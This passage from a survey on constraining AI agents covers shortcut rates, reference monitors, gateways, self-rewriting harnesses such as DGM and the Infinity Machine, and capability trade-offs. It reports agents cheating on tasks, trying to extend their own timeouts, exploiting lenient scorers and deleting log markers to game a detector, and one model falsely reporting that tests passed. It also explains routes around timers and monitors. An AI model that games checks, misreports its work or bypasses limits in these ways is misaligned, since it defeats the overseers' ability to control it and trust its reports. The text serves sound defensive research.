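A limit can also change how attractive the remaining routes are. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter budgets and stricter requirements, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model took more shortcuts on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though an increase that small in a single model could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder.

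Removing a useful tool could have the same effect. In the invented example, if the honest route took much more work without the tool, more than one in seven of the displaced attempts might use the loophole, as might some of the 60 attempts that were originally honest. A limit that blocks only a shortcut and leaves the honest route as easy as before avoids this problem.

But harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Honest success was impossible at every difficulty, so harder tasks did not make honesty less rewarding. They may have made cheating harder, since an agent needs to understand a complicated program before it can get around its tests.

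Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating by letting agents stop and report that a task needed a person's attention. This gave the agents an honest way to finish, while leaving every way of cheating available. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

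## How can a limit be put where the agent cannot change it?

An enforced limit, such as a two-hour timer, needs a program to apply it, and the agent must not be able to change or bypass that program. Moving the limit to a separate file doesn't help if the agent can write to that file. Even a read-only file isn't enough if the agent can do the same work without running it.

### One timer in three places

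Suppose an agent is improving a training script, and its operator wants each run to last at most two hours. A run times out, and the agent concludes that the experiment needs four hours.

If the timer is in the training script, the agent can extend the limit by changing one number and then restart the run, much as The AI Scientist tried to do. The agent has permission to edit the script, so an operator who doesn't read the change will notice it only when a run passes two hours.

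The operator could instead put the timer in a launcher, a small program that starts the training script and stops it after two hours. The agent can then reorganise the script without accidentally removing the limit. But if the agent's account can write to the launcher file, the agent can raise the limit there just as easily, and an instruction not to do so is only a stated limit. The separation still makes tampering easier to detect, because ordinary work on the training script gives the agent no reason to edit the launcher. Any change to that file is therefore a warning sign, and the operator can find it by comparing the file with the original.

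In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, a model that could rewrite an agent's whole harness raised the cap on the agent's turns from 12 to 28. This broke no rule, because the cap was in one of the files the model was supposed to improve. In another version, a separate gate had to accept each change. The gate rejected an increase to 18 turns because the agent did worse on validation tasks and used more text than a fixed budget allowed.

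In the safest arrangement, the launcher runs as a separate process outside the agent's sandbox, and the sandbox mounts the launcher file read-only. If the agent tries to raise the time limit from two hours to four, the operating system returns an error, and the next run still stops after two. The agent can then make the experiment faster or ask a person for more time. It can also read the limit in the file before planning an experiment, whereas The AI Scientist's instructions did not include one.

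For this to work, the agent's account must also be unable to stop the launcher or change how the sandbox mounts the file. The number of hours must be read-only too, because otherwise the agent could change the limit by editing the file where the launcher looks it up. When time runs out, the timer must end the work, including any other processes the script has started. In tests of agent frameworks, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that a reported timeout did not always stop the work.

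### The three demands on a reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to get at data they were not cleared to see. The report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running it may do.

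Anderson made three demands on the mechanism that does this checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can get past it.
- It must always be consulted. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

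A Honeywell computer of the time failed these demands. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write data elsewhere, the operating system did so for it, mostly with the memory check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely.

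The agent can change a timer in the training script or in a writable launcher. A read-only launcher prevents this, but an agent with a command line may still be able to bypass the timer by starting the training script directly. One way to prevent that is to make the graphics processor available only in containers that the launcher starts.

A timer is small enough to check, but the operating system it relies on is not. Modern operating systems are far larger than the one Anderson considered too big. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents from Google DeepMind and lists the core of the operating system among the parts that have to be trusted. In practice, people meet the third demand for the rules they write themselves and rely on wide use and testing for everything underneath.

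Instructions in a prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that this text can override the rule. The paper adds that the check must be outside the model and must also cover every path.

The same questions apply to other resources:

| Resource | A limit outside the agent's reach | What would leave a way around it |
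|---|---|---|
| Files | The sandbox mounts protected folders read-only | The program loads a second copy from a writable folder |
| Settings | The settings tool refuses protected changes | The agent can write to the settings file by other means |
| Network | The sandbox blocks all traffic except through one gateway | A permitted service forwards requests to other sites |
| Storage | The operating system sets a quota on the agent's disk space | The agent can also write to a shared disk with no quota |
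| Spending | The program that forwards paid requests checks the total first | The agent has another key whose spending nobody counts |

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that applies most of these limits at once and can rewrite parts of itself. Ganesan, an independent researcher, used it in October 2026 on problems in fields such as quantum information and chip design.

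The parts the agent can change are called the *genome*. They include its prompts, tools, accumulated advice and procedure for making improvements. The rest is the *kernel*, meaning the system's protected core rather than an operating system kernel. It holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. Anything the agent might legitimately want to change belongs in the genome, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

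An attempt at a problem goes through these steps:

1. The kernel starts a fresh container with the network off by default and the main file system read-only. The agent gets the genome, the public part of the task and an earlier solution. The kernel's code, its scoring programs, the hidden data and all credentials stay outside.
2. The agent works for up to about an hour. Before each call to the language model, the kernel compares the run's cost with a cap, $4 by default, and ends the run if the cost has reached it. The last call can therefore take a run slightly over the cap. Since any call could be the last, the agent has to save its work as it goes.
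3. The kernel scores the solution in a separate sandbox. It keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls and does not rely on the agent's account of what it ran. If a task has hidden data, the score on that data is the one that counts.

Changes to the genome go through another set of checks. A change may affect at most 12 files, all in the genome, and the kernel rejects it if any protected file differs by even one byte. The kernel then tests the new version on two sets of tasks and rejects it if performance drops noticeably on either set or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the old cost. If the score improves by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds the change until a person has reviewed it, because a gain that large could be a breakthrough or could come from a loophole. A person must also approve any scoring program that an agent writes, except in a fully autonomous mode.

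Some of these protections have been used more than others. Ganesan introduced the spending cap after a single run cost $7.15, and five later runs reached it. The gate has checked only one change that the system wrote for itself. That change added four pieces of advice, and the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan reports no attempt to alter a protected file, so there is no evidence of how that check would handle one. Ganesan also saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the records systematically.

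The scoring programs were the weak point. Agents exploited lenient ones four times, usually within one round of the search. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent turned four of the network's five adjustable numbers into constants in the code, so the scoring program counted only one. In another task, agents searched measurements of starlight for the dips that planets cause. One agent noticed that the scoring program gave unlimited extra credit for single dips and submitted 240 of them.

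Ganesan admits that two evaluators written by the operator were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Agents could exploit them without editing them, because making a scoring program read-only prevents agents from changing it but doesn't correct its author's mistakes.

The autonomous mode had a similar problem. In this mode, an agent writes the scoring program, the kernel tries it on known cases, a second agent attacks it, and a third checks the final result without seeing the program. In one of three runs, the first agent set the scale backwards, so a better solution would have received a lower score. None of the checks caught this. The run found no better solution, so the mistake did not affect its result.

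### Boundaries for harnesses that rewrite themselves

In their November 2026 survey, Shah and Kathrotia propose four boundaries for self-improving harnesses. They summarize the main idea as a rule that a harness able to change must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs.

The boundary on grading and logs is the read-only storage they recommend for both. The boundary on permissions is that a modified harness may never have wider access to files, the network or other programs than the version it came from. If Pₙ is the set of permissions in version n, this means

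Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ.

No version can then have more access than the first, however many rounds the search lasts. Without this rule, small increases could add up to a large one, even if each seemed reasonable to whoever approved it.

Shah and Kathrotia's boundary on memory is harder to enforce. They would treat saved memories, learned rules and generated plugins as untrusted, because a bad instruction saved during one task can affect many later ones. They recommend recording where each item came from, but acknowledge that this mainly helps people detect problems. They also recommend retesting old versions whenever the safety rules become stricter, since a version that scored well under looser rules may otherwise stay in use.

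The last boundary is ordinary software testing. Automated tests should cover the new code, including its error handling, which may rarely run in normal use.

### A gateway between the agent and its tools

Many agents mostly work through outside services, such as a payment system or a customer database. For these agents, the check can go in a *gateway*, a program that every request to these services must pass through. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in a closed environment where network controls block all traffic except through the gateway, so the agent cannot contact the payment system directly. One sample policy allows a refund only if it is below 500, and no wording in the agent's prompt or memory can change that limit.

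*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) explains why the services' own access controls are not enough. Suppose an agent is summarizing the open issues in one engineering project with a login that can read many projects. The service will accept a request for any of them, because it checks only whether the login permits the request, not whether the task requires it.

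Their gateway applies two policies to each request. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can reduce it but not increase it. If C is the set of requests the login permits, O the set the owner permits and A the set the agent's own policy permits, the agent can make only the requests in

C ∩ O ∩ A.

Every request is denied by default, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible. The gateway can also remove records or fields from a reply before the agent sees them.

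Millstone and colleagues tested this with four models on simulated versions of two business systems. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the gateway reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but agents also completed fewer tasks. With the gateway in place, four answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had worked out without ever receiving it.

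A gateway also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. *Bounded Agents* (2026) recommends that it refuse requests when it cannot complete its checks or record the result, and that the services keep their own access controls. *Kairos* (2026) adds that a monitor must notify the agent when it refuses an action, so that the agent does not continue as if the action had succeeded.

### Why a command line undoes narrower permissions

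Anderson noted in 1972 that a system for answering database queries could be reasonably secure on the computers of the time, provided that its users could not do general programming. An agent with a general-purpose command line or code interpreter does not meet that condition. If an operator removes the tool for deleting files and limits the file editor to one folder, an agent with a command line can still delete or edit any file that its account permits.

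Hossain and Mahmud's check on settings blocked every forbidden change in their tests, but an agent can get around it by using a command line instead of the settings tool. In the public version of Dispach, an agent can turn on a command line and use it in the same session, because newly enabled tools no longer need a restart. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that anyone relying on the check must not give the agent a command line.

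Coding agents can hardly do without a tool for running commands, since they have to run tests. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), any command can read passwords and keys stored in its environment and contact any internal service the network allows.

For these agents, the limits have to apply below the command line, to the account, the files and the network connection. *Kairos* compares a monitor placed among the tools, which detects only the actions an agent declares, with one placed where data enters and leaves the sandbox, which covers every channel.

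A short command can run a long script, so checking the text of each command is not enough. Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, first runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls, and holds back its network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

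### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

A limit on single actions can fail even when every action is checked against it. The two-hour timer, for example, limits the length of a run but not the number of runs. An agent that saves its progress and resumes in a new run can train for four hours without breaking the limit. If the operator cares about total time, the launcher has to add up the time across runs.

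A policy that only requires each refund to be below 500 allows ten refunds of 499, which total 4,990. Limiting the total requires a record that the agent cannot alter. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor that deducts from the agent's quota before the tool runs. If it deducted afterwards, two simultaneous requests might both use the last of the quota.

Whether other combinations of actions are safe depends on what the data contains. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project online. If the file contains a private key, publishing it exposes the key. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5. A fixed rule works badly here because it must either block publishing even when the file is harmless or allow it even when the file contains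 a private key.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules about the order in which an agent may use tools. Such a rule could forbid publishing after copying, but it would apply equally to harmless and secret files.

Tether instead attaches a label to each file and updates it as data moves. Sistla and colleagues give an example with a public status report and a confidential inventory:

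1. The agent uploads the report. The report's label is "public", so Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to "sensitive".
3. The agent repeats the upload command from the first step, and Tether refuses.

The label follows the data through any number of temporary files. However, Tether cannot track exactly how a program uses the data it reads. If a script reads a sensitive file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contained the sensitive data, so it sometimes blocks harmless work.

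### Settings that nobody has thought of yet

A *default-deny* list names the permitted changes and forbids all others. Hossain and Mahmud's settings tool has one, so when the software gains a new setting, an agent cannot change it until a developer adds it to the list. If the developer forgets, the agent cannot change a setting it might need to, and someone will probably notice. With a list of forbidden changes, an omission may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

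The default-deny list is not enough on its own in Dispach, because some permitted settings contain protected ones. For instance, an agent may change its message channels, but the value for a channel includes the list of people who can contact the agent. The tool therefore also checks for a list of protected names anywhere inside a new value. Developers have to add to this second list as they find more to protect. It covered six settings during the experiments and now covers nine categories, including which of the owner's accounts the agent can use.

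Hossain and Mahmud tried 17 changes designed to find gaps between the two lists. The list of protected settings stopped five and the default-deny list stopped four. The tool saved the other eight, none of which loosened a limit.

*Nothing Breaks* (2026) suggests also checking the result of a change. When an agent writes to a configuration file, a program tests whether the required properties still hold. If one doesn't, the program blocks the change or refers it to a person. For the timer, the property might be that every run ends within two hours. The check would then catch any edit that broke this, whichever setting it involved, but someone has to think of the property first.

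### Good and bad uses of the same action

None of these methods checks whether an agent uses a permitted action well. The read-only timer stops any experiment still running after two hours, however promising, but doesn't stop one that finishes in time and learns from the test data. In Ganesan's planet search, a solution with 240 doubtful dips was submitted in the same way as a legitimate one.

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks break no rule about files, networks or privileges, and that no formal monitor could block them without also blocking useful work. For example, an agent allowed to edit a program can make bad changes to it as easily as good ones.

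Human approval can cover some of these cases, but software can enforce only that someone gave it. The monitor in *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but not whether the reviewer decided correctly.

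## What does narrowing cost in capability?

A limit can block useful work as well as harmful work, so people who set one usually expect worse results. Sometimes they get them and may not notice, because nobody sees the solutions that the limit excluded. But some limits have caused no measurable loss in capability, and a few have improved the results.

### A smaller space with better answers

Besides looking for large cap sets in particular dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to study how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions rises. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the quantity of interest is the *capacity*

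C = sup cₙ^(1/n),

the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds, whatever n is. Mathematicians had proved that C is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756.

To raise the lower bound, researchers build *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. All the vectors have the same number of non-zero entries, no two have them in exactly the same positions, and any three must differ in a particular way. With 12 entries, seven of them non-zero, there are 792 ways to choose the positions, so the set can hold at most 792 vectors. FunSearch found a program that builds a set of that size, which raised the bound slightly, to 2.2184.

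The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 entries as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group left the whole set unchanged. They decided to search only for sets with this kind of symmetry.

The symmetry reduces the number of choices in the search to about a fortieth. There are 792 × 2⁷ = 101,376 vectors with seven non-zero entries out of 12. The symmetry groups them into 2,432 families, and each family has to go into the set whole or stay out.

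The saving let FunSearch work with longer vectors. It found a full-size set for 15 entries and a partial set of 237,984 vectors for 24 entries, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this a great improvement over the previous 20 years of research, though it is still far below 2.756. The results improved even though symmetric sets are rare and the restriction therefore ruled out nearly all candidates.

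However, the researchers learned of the symmetry from a search that did not require it. Other restrictions have led to worse results on the same family of problems. In eight dimensions, the best earlier construction combined cap sets from lower dimensions. FunSearch was not limited to such combinations and found a larger set of 512 points. How much a restriction reduces capability depends on whether the good solutions satisfy it, and people often learn this only by searching without it.

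### A way of moving that a limit had hidden

Researchers who train simulated humanoids to walk often end an attempt as soon as the body falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), a study of simulated characters that learn from example movements, explains why this helps. An untrained character falls constantly, so without the cutoff most of the early training data would show it struggling on the ground. Ending the attempt also denies the character any further reward, which discourages falling.

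Dharna and colleagues include a case in which the humanoid had no such height limit and learned to move around without using its feet. With the limit, an attempt to move this way would presumably have ended before the humanoid got anywhere, and more training would not have helped.

Losing this gait doesn't matter if the aim is upright walking. But if the aim is to collect as many ways of moving as possible, perhaps for a robot that may damage its feet, the limit rules out a whole class of them. This loss doesn't show up in the scores, because a search that keeps the limit still produces good walkers.

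### The AI Scientist without a template

The second version of The AI Scientist dropped the human-written templates used in the first. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: someone had to write a new template for every new topic, and the system's experiments were short-sighted because each change to the code built directly on the one before.

The new version first proposes a research idea in general terms, as in a grant application, and checks it against published papers. It then writes its own code and explores variations in a tree. Each *node* of the tree is one experiment, with its script, results and plots. The search has four stages:

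1. Get a basic version of the experiment to run.
2. Tune its settings until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main research plan.
4. Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter.

In each stage, a language model writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script. If the script crashes, the system marks that attempt, called a node, as buggy. A model that can read images also inspects the plots and marks the node as buggy if a legend is missing or a graph is misleading. The system then picks several nodes to develop in parallel. For each pick, it has a preset probability of choosing a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it tries to improve the working node that a language model judges most promising. The best node of one stage becomes the starting point of the next, so the project can continue when an idea on one branch fails.

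The last two stages still end when the computing budget runs out. In the third stage, the system suggests making experiments more complex if they finish much sooner than their allotted time.

The developers tested this version by submitting three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organizers' consent. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The paper reported that a training method had failed to help, which fit the workshop's focus on disappointing results. The other two papers did not reach the threshold. The developers had decided beforehand to withdraw all three regardless of the outcome.

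The achievement is real but modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People also selected the most promising ideas and papers at each stage, though they did not edit them.

The new version's independence from human code is also disputed. The blogger lovkush, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, notes that the prompt for generating ideas requires that a proposal "can be done starting from the provided codebase". The released example files contain generic code for loading data and training a network, so they shape the ideas much less than the old templates, each of which was a complete experiment on one question. The blogger, who admits to having read the code only quickly, concludes that the claim to have eliminated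 human-written templates is literally false, but that the new version can study a much wider range of questions.

Neither of the developers' main accounts describes a trial that isolates the template's effect by giving both versions the same topics, model and budget. The 2025 paper compares them by listing their features, and the older version's entry under results judged by people is "Not Submitted". The best available evidence is a note on the project's code page, which lovkush quotes. In it, the developers acknowledge that the new version doesn't necessarily write better papers, particularly where a strong template exists, and that it succeeds less often. In their own experience, then, the template made the system more reliable but limited its range.

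### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) offers better measurements, because its developers removed some of its freedom and ran it again. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

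The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a command line and a basic file editor. Only the code around the model can change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. A model reads the parent's test logs and suggests a new feature, and the parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

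After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

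Zhang and colleagues then restricted the search in three ways. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

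On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 percentage points. It gained 19 when the original agent made every change, so that improvements in coding could not feed back into the next edit. It gained only 3 without the archive, which let the search return to older and weaker agents. Access to these earlier agents therefore contributed more to the gain than improving the agent that made the edits. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent might have abandoned that line.

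These differences are less certain than they look in the table. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and on the Polyglot subset the second and third versions trailed the full system by only four and five tasks. The full system did give similar results across three runs on Polyglot.

The gains also carried over unevenly to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

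Every agent in the DGM experiments ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit and little network access. Agents could not edit the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents. The archive recorded every change, so people could trace where a feature came from. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. This is compatible with the later audit that flagged suspected tampering in many of DGM's rounds, since tampering need not be malicious.

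### Gaming a check for false records

Zhang and colleagues describe one clear case of gaming. When a conversation became very long, the underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling any tool. It once reported that a set of tests had all passed when it had run none of them. The researchers set DGM to evolve an agent that no longer did this.

To detect false records of tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A separate function searched the model's ordinary text for these markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for producing no false records and one for using tools in every call to the model.

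One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors' changes had included better logging of tool use and deleting false records from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, one of which removed the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. The function then found no markers in the model's text and reported no false records, although the problem remained.

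The researchers hid the detection function from the agents and found that gaming was more common when they left it visible. But the function depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote, so part of the check was still in the editable region, where only a stated limit protected it.

Moving the markers to a program outside the agent's reach would have closed this route with little loss of capability. Freezing all the logging code would have sacrificed more, because the honest agent's progress began with changes to that code. A few lines made the difference in this case, which shows why the size of the editable region is a poor guide to either the gain or the risk of letting an agent edit it.

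### What later systems gained from more freedom, and from less

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let DGM modify the procedure that decides what to improve next, which had been fixed. This brought no advantage in coding. The new system rose from 14% to 34% on the Polyglot subset, compared with 14% to 38% for the original.

Outside coding, the difference was large. The original DGM's fixed procedure was written for coding, and its median score was 0 when the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The wider system reached 0.71, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format, which the starting agent failed to do. When people rewrote DGM's procedure for the new task, it reached 0.59, and the remaining gap could be due to chance, so the extra freedom mostly saved human work. The main experiments still kept the wider system's evaluation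 and choice of parents fixed.

Scores have risen quickly since 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot for the system presented in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). That system bases each change on comparisons across several tasks and lines of descent, whereas earlier systems used a single failed attempt. These scores aren't directly comparable to DGM's 50% because they come from different, newer underlying models.

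*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison of DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE, because all three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform. ELITE, which the researchers built, never tests new agents on coding tasks during the search. It writes seven improvements to the same agent, compares their code, and combines the parts that fit together. DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, to guide their search. The other two columns show scores on tests that were not used in the search.

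| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

DGM gained 27 points on the tasks that guided its search and nothing on the others. ELITE had less information to work with but improved more generally. Much of the apparent capability of a system like DGM may be adaptation to one set of tasks, so the benefit of a wider search should be measured on tasks that the search has never used.

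ELITE also has two gates that each new version must pass. They run the code and check that it still has the required connections to other programs and has changed only what it is allowed to change. When Ren and colleagues removed the gates, the average score across the three tests fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Without the gates, broken versions could become the basis for later ones. The gates therefore improved performance here, but because the experiment removed all the checks together, it doesn't show how much the rule about permitted changes contributed.

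### A free coding agent against structured search

Systems like these impose a procedure on the model as well as limits on what it may edit. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such procedures help by giving four agents 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating a patient's risk of a particular outcome from hospital data. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and each attempted every task three times on identical machines without internet access.

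Codex had no prescribed way of working. The autoresearch agent was Codex with instructions to make one change at a time and keep it only if the score improved. AIDE, a research agent, searches a tree of programs and always develops the best one. The fourth agent was the template-free AI Scientist, with paper-writing turned off. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than uninformative ones, and 1 is perfect.

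| Agent | Average score | Valid runs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.517 | 100% | 0.086 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 100% | 0.075 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 100% | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist, template-free | 0.355 | 73% | 0.072 |
| Simple standard models | 0.487 | – | 0.027 |

Each run had 12 hours, so each agent had 540 hours in total. Agents with equal hours may still differ in spending, because one may call the model far more often than another.

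The autoresearch rule caused no measurable loss in capability. The two tree searches, AIDE and the AI Scientist, did worse than Codex, the free agent. Most of the AI Scientist's shortfall came from submitting 12 invalid sets of predictions in 45 runs. Without those runs, its average rises to 0.467, close to AIDE's. The invalid submissions are consistent with its developers' remark about lower success rates. But AIDE and the AI Scientist differ from Codex in all their software, and Zhou and colleagues had to adapt both to the 12-hour budget, so the gap does not isolate the effect of structure.

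The last column shows *calibration error*, the average gap between the risk a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. Codex and autoresearch beat the simple models on the main score, but their calibration errors were about three times as large, so a doctor who relied on their percentages could be badly misled.

Zhou and colleagues greatly reduced this problem on one task by adding calibration to the stated goal, without taking any freedom away from the agents. The average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the agents still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. When harm comes from an incomplete goal, correcting the goal can sacrifice less capability than narrowing the search.

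### When is it worth widening?

The reasonable rule is to widen an agent's limits only if the added benefit exceeds the added expected harm. If ΔB is the increase in expected benefit, pᵢ the increase in the probability of harm i, and hᵢ the cost of that harm, the condition is

ΔB > Σ pᵢhᵢ.

Suppose an agent that improves training scripts is allowed to change only the optimizer's settings, and its operator is considering letting it edit the whole script. The numbers in this example are invented.

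| Outcome of a run | Value or cost | Narrow | Wide | Change per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful improvement | $2,000 | 10% | 14% | $80 more benefit |
| False result that someone acts on | $3,000 | 1% | 3% | $60 more harm |
| Shared storage wiped | $500,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | $50 more harm |

Widening the limits adds $110 of harm per run and only $80 of benefit, so the operator should keep them narrow. Enforcing one limit can make it worthwhile to loosen others, however. Suppose a sandbox that cuts the agent off from shared storage costs $5 per run. The last harm disappears and the total falls to $65, which is less than the $80 benefit, so widening becomes worthwhile.

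Whether widening is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of wiping the storage, which is the hardest number to estimate. Without the sandbox, widening breaks even when that chance is 1 in 25,000 per run. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the operator would need about 75,000 runs without an accident. Few operators have that many, so it usually makes more sense to block rare, severe harms than to estimate how likely they are.

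The rule requires no estimate of harm when a restriction improves results, as FunSearch's symmetry and ELITE's gates did, because no capability is lost. In DGM, letting improved agents make the changes added 11 points on SWE-bench, which gives at least a partial measure of the benefit, but nobody has measured the harm that came with those points on a comparable scale.

### Measuring what a limit puts out of reach

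*Where to Search* (Song, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much harder it is to reach a goal when the search is limited. The theory treats a search as a series of moves between states, such as one version of a program and the next. A *safety envelope* lists the only moves the agent can make.

Let Nₙ be the number of permitted paths of n moves from the start to the goal. Song combines them in a single sum,

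P(p) = N₀ + N₁p + N₂p² + N₃p³ + …,

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that gives longer paths less weight. The critical value p_c is the smallest p at which the sum reaches 1. The *coverage index* is 1 − p_c, and a higher index means that the goal is easier to reach.

Suppose, for example, that an agent starts in one corner of a 3-by-3 grid and has to reach the opposite corner by moving only right or up. There are six four-move paths, so p_c solves 6p⁴ = 1 and the index is about 0.36. If the envelope forbids the center square, only two paths remain and the index falls to about 0.16. The shortest route still takes four moves, so measuring distance alone would miss the loss.

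However, a designer can't use the index to determine whether a limit rules out a solution or leaves one way to reach it. If the envelope leaves just one path, the sum reaches 1 only when p is 1, and the index is 0. An unreachable goal also scores 0.

Song describes the theory as a way to quantify the trade-off between safety and reachability, but it measures only reachability. The envelope labels each move as allowed or forbidden without estimating how much harm the move could do, so someone has to judge that first. The index might help, since it can be calculated for harmful states as well as useful ones.

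The theory has had little testing. In one trial, language models chose steps across a small grid toward a target. In the other, a system searched for formulas to fit a dataset, and Song analyzed 34,651 of its moves. Both trials supported the assumption that such searches rarely loop. But Song derived the envelopes from moves the models had already made, without imposing a safety limit, so neither trial measured how much capability such a limit takes away. Song recommends starting with a strict envelope and loosening it as the search approaches the edge of what it can reach, and leaves detailed experiments to future work.

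## Can open-ended search be kept within safe bounds?

Unlike the searches described so far, which had a target such as a larger cap set or a higher score on coding tasks, *open-ended search* has no fixed target and is meant to keep producing new kinds of results for as long as it runs. Nobody can therefore list beforehand everything it should be allowed to find. Methods from robotics and medicine can keep a search safe when the candidates are a few numerical settings and small changes in them have small effects. Nobody has shown how to do the same for programs or plans written in ordinary language, except by first testing them where they can do no harm.

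### Why search without a target?

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that pursuing a target can lead a search away from the solution, and gives the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap. You have to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate results *stepping stones*, and a search that keeps only higher-scoring results discards them.

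Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the target and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors among the current candidates and an archive of past ones:

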